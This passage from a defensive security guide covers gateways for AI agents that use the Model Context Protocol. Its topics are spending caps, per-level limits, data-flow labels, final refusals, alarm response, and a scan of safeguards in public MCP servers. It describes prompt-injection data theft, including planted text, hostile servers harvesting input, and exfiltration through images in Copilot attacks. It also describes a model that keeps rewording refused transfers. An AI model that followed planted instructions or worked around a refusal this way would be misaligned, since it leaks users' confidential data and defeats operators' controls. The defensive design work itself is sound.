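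The gateway makes the reservation last, just before dispatch, because it ties up money that other agents may need. If a person took ten minutes to approve a call, an early reservation would hold that money during the wait. The gateway should also store the exact arguments the person approved and refuse the call if the arguments have changed by the time it runs. If the reservation fails, the gateway gives back the outbound quota because nothing was sent.

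Chen and colleagues' gateway saves the reservation and the intended call before running anything, so a record that the call may have run survives a crash. It also records a result's cost before deciding whether to release the result to the model, so it can withhold a suspicious result and still account for its cost. Withholding the result keeps planted text out of the conversation, where it could prompt another call.

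A server can complicate this sequence by asking for more input before it completes a call. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the tool-call section of the current specification, allows this and gives a request for the user's GitHub username as an example. The host then repeats the call with the answer. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) adds that a server may also ask the host's model to generate text. A hostile server could request input to collect data, or request generated text to run up the operator's bill. The gateway should treat each answer as a new outgoing call, with its own label check, quota charge and reservation.

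### How the controls affect one another

A spending cap cannot detect theft. In the supplier theft, the session has processed 9,000 input tokens, which cost about $0.02, by the time the price leaves the company. The honest session, with one mail search and one visit to the supplier's website, also processes 9,000 tokens, so any cap low enough to stop the theft would stop the honest session too. For the same reason, a session that earns a larger budget through verified progress should not also get a larger outbound quota.

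Controls against theft can also cause exhaustion. The Model Context Protocol specification separates protocol errors, such as a call to an unknown tool, from execution errors, such as a date in the wrong format, and recommends passing execution errors to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. Retrying makes sense for a mistyped date, but if the gateway reported a refused transfer the same way, the model might keep trying new wordings and addresses. With refusals of 100 tokens each, a session that spent 40 model calls on this would process 158,000 input tokens and cost about $0.32 without sending any data out.

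Refusals should therefore be final. The gateway returns an error stating that the transfer is not allowed and that retrying will not help. It records the destination and the labels involved so that it can reject later attempts without repeating the more resource-intensive checks. The model can still work on the rest of the task, but the gateway pauses the session after a few further attempts. Model Context Protocol also advises programs to make their own errors impossible to mistake for errors from the other side. Otherwise, someone reading the trace might blame the supplier's server for the gateway's refusal.

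Making a refusal final is harmful when the refusal was wrong, because agents often find an acceptable alternative after a block. If the refusal is final only for the same data and destination, agents can still use those alternatives.

Checks that call a model need their own budget or a share of the session's. If a hostile page provoked 40 outgoing calls and a second model read 5,000 tokens to judge each one, the checks alone would cost $0.40 in input, four times the session's cap. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 study of denial-of-service attacks on the guardrails themselves. Chen and colleagues charge every auxiliary model call to the same ledger as the agent's own calls. When the budget runs out, the gateway must refuse any transfer it hasn't checked. Otherwise, an attacker could exhaust the budget first and then steal the data.

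Trimming the conversation to save money can also defeat the label checks. If the host replaced a confidential thread with a summary and stored it as new, unlabelled text, the next call could leak the price.

The trace's records of refused calls need the most protection, because they contain the arguments that included private data. In the open part of the trace, the gateway can store a keyed fingerprint of each sensitive value. Investigators could then see, for example, that the same price appeared in three sessions without reading the price itself. A fingerprint made without a secret key would not protect a short price, because anyone could compute the fingerprints of all possible prices and compare them with the stored one.

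HTTP headers need the same care. MCP now lets a server's developer mark a tool parameter so that the client copies its value into a header, where network equipment can read it without opening the message. The specification warns developers not to mark passwords, keys or personal data this way. If a developer ignores the warning, a gateway that logs headers but not message bodies could still store this data.

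### Limits set at several levels

The provider, the organisation, the application's developer and the user may each set limits on the same call. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the host enforce every limit that applies, with the strictest taking precedence. They did not test this policy.

The comparison has to use what is left at each level, because the lowest limit is not always the one that matters. If L is a limit, S the amount spent and P the amount reserved for calls in progress, the session may spend the smallest value of

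L − S − P

across all levels. Suppose the assistant's next model call needs a reservation of $0.034.

| Level | Limit | Spent or reserved | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider account, per month | $10,000 | $6,200 | $3,800 |
| Organisation, per day | $500 | $499.98 | $0.02 |
| Application, per day | $200 | $140 | $60 |
| User, per day | $5 | $1.20 | $3.80 |
| Session | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.09 |

The session has the lowest limit, but the organisation's balance blocks the call. The gateway has to reserve the amount at all five levels in one step, so that two applications cannot both reserve the same money from the organisation's balance.

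The same principle applies to destinations. The permitted hosts are those on every level's list, so a user could remove a host for a sensitive task but not add one.

The table also shows the weakness of a shared limit. With 500 employees and a personal limit of $5, 100 people (or 100 hijacked assistants) can use up the organisation's $500, and the other 400 employees can't work. The operator could guarantee each employee $0.50 a day and put the remaining $250 in a common pool. A user at the $5 limit would draw $4.50 from the pool, so 56 such users would empty it, but everyone else would keep their $0.50, enough for about 35 honest sessions at the $0.014 mean that Zhang and colleagues measured.

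### Responding to an alarm

The two abuses call for different responses because the cap limits the money lost in a runaway session, but stolen data cannot be recalled. When the operator cannot yet tell which abuse caused an alarm, the response to theft should come first.

| Decision | Suspected theft | Runaway session |
|---|---|---|
| What to suspend | The session's outgoing calls, and all agents' calls to that destination | New model calls by the session, its sub-agents and programs they started |
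| What to revoke | Keys, sharing links and handles that the session could read | Usually nothing, or approval of the tool that prolonged it |
| Half-finished actions | Do not resend; assume that an uncertain transfer arrived | Repeat only what trusted records show did not happen |
| Evidence to keep | Full arguments and results, labels, and the source of the planted text | Token counts, reservations, repeated calls and the provider's usage report |
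| How to resume | A new session from the user's request, without the suspect content | Verified facts and a separate recovery budget |

Chen and colleagues' tests support the recovery procedure for runaway sessions. No published test appears to cover the response to theft.

Automatic responses should be easy to reverse because most alarms are false. Holding a session for a few minutes does little harm, but a company with 1,000 false alerts a day cannot replace its keys for each one. A person should confirm the theft before the operator revokes credentials, except when a decoy value has left the company, since that is strong evidence by itself.

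Stopping the session does not stop everything it started. In one of the Copilot attacks, a background service opened the attacker's address from a file the agent had saved, so the operator should also quarantine files the session wrote. An MCP server may also still hold the session's state, such as an open browser. A server that keeps state between calls gives the model an identifier called a handle, which remains valid after the connection closes. If the server has no login, anyone with the handle can use it. The Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project, notes that implementers are responsible for expiry and cleanup. An operator who connects outside servers should therefore find out in advance how to cancel a handle.

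Some secrets, such as the price, cannot be revoked. If the price has leaked, the purchasing department needs to know before the meeting so it can change its negotiating position.

The gateway should save a copy of the tool descriptions the session used, because MCP allows a server's list of tools to change. By the time someone investigates, a hostile server may have restored a harmless description. The operator should also compare the gateway's ledger with the provider's usage report. If the provider billed for more than the gateway recorded, someone may be using the key outside the gateway, and in that case a cost alarm does require replacing the key.

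Chen and colleagues describe a host that checks the application's records when it finds a half-finished action. The host keeps the action if it succeeded and refuses to repeat it if it can't determine the outcome from those records. It rechecks the user's permissions before resuming. The full transcript stays in the audit record but never returns to the model.

In the tests, 77% of the subtasks that entered recovery after the added messages eventually finished, compared with 81% after padded results and 59% after false timeouts. The false timeouts were easier to handle than real ones in one respect, because the test intercepted each call before it reached the tool, so none of the supposedly failed actions had taken place. After a real timeout, the message may already have been sent, and the test doesn't show whether recovery avoids sending it twice.

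### What MCP leaves to the host

The specification divides responsibility among the server, the host and the client, which is the part of the host that talks to one server.

| Duty | Who carries it | Strength of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and clean up outputs | Server | Must |
| Treat a tool's claims about its own behaviour as untrusted, unless the server is trusted | Client | Must |
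| Ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and show the inputs first | Client | Should |
| Enforce security policy and consent, keep the full conversation and control what passes between servers | Host | Described as its role |

Most of the strongest requirements apply to the server, and a hostile server will ignore them. The operator then relies on the client and host to carry out their own duties. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* likewise describes the revision as moving critical security duties from the protocol to developers and platform operators.

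MCP has no protocol-level session, so a server cannot reliably count the calls in one. It also cannot see the full conversation or calls to other servers. Only the host or its gateway can therefore enforce a session's limits or detect that private mail from one server is about to go to another. MCP's annotations on tool results can specify the content's intended audience, its importance and when it last changed, but not which outside parties may receive it, so the host has to create its own labels for where the data came from.

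The current version of the Model Context Protocol makes metering easier because every web request to a server must name its method and tool in the headers, so a gateway can count calls without reading the message (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The Agentic AI Foundation advises that gateways reject requests whose headers and body don't match, since a call could otherwise be counted as one tool but run another. A gateway can enforce call limits from the headers alone, but it still has to read the arguments to check for data theft.

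Tools can also supply interactive pages, which the host displays in an isolated frame. According to Model Context Protocol, actions started from these pages go through the same audit and consent path as direct tool calls. An operator should check whether that path also covers images the page loads, because in several thefts from Copilot the data left through images rather than tool calls.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that protocols could give the host more information, such as the size of a result, the usage so far and the task's authorised budget, as well as a way to refuse. The host would use these figures in its decision but would not treat them as authorisation to use resources, because a hostile server could supply false ones.

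### Safeguards in public server code

Zhang and colleagues scanned server and transport code published up to 30 March 2026 and found signs of a safeguard in only 71 of 3,830 public MCP repositories. They started with 4,535 candidates and kept those with suitable source files in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript or Go. They looked for text patterns that indicate four kinds of safeguard: token limits, rate controls, limits on turns or tool calls, and spending budgets. Of the 71 repositories, 67 showed one kind and the other four showed two or three.

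The researchers manually checked 20 repositories with a match and 20 without, and agreed with the scan every time. With a sample of only 20, the scan could still have missed safeguards in up to about 14% of the repositories it marked as having none. A further check of 80 such repositories, 60 of which contained related terms, found three with ordinary rate controls. The researchers did not count these, so some servers in the "none" group do slow down their callers.

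Besides private gateways, the scan could not detect private code, a provider's account ceiling, or limits that an operator sets when installing the software. Some of these safeguards also do not belong in the servers it scanned. A server does not know how many tokens the host's model has processed or what they cost, so it cannot enforce the session's spending cap. The absence of all four kinds of safeguard from every server is therefore weak evidence of how well hosts protect themselves. All four kinds limit usage, so the scan also provides no estimate of how many servers restrict where data may go.
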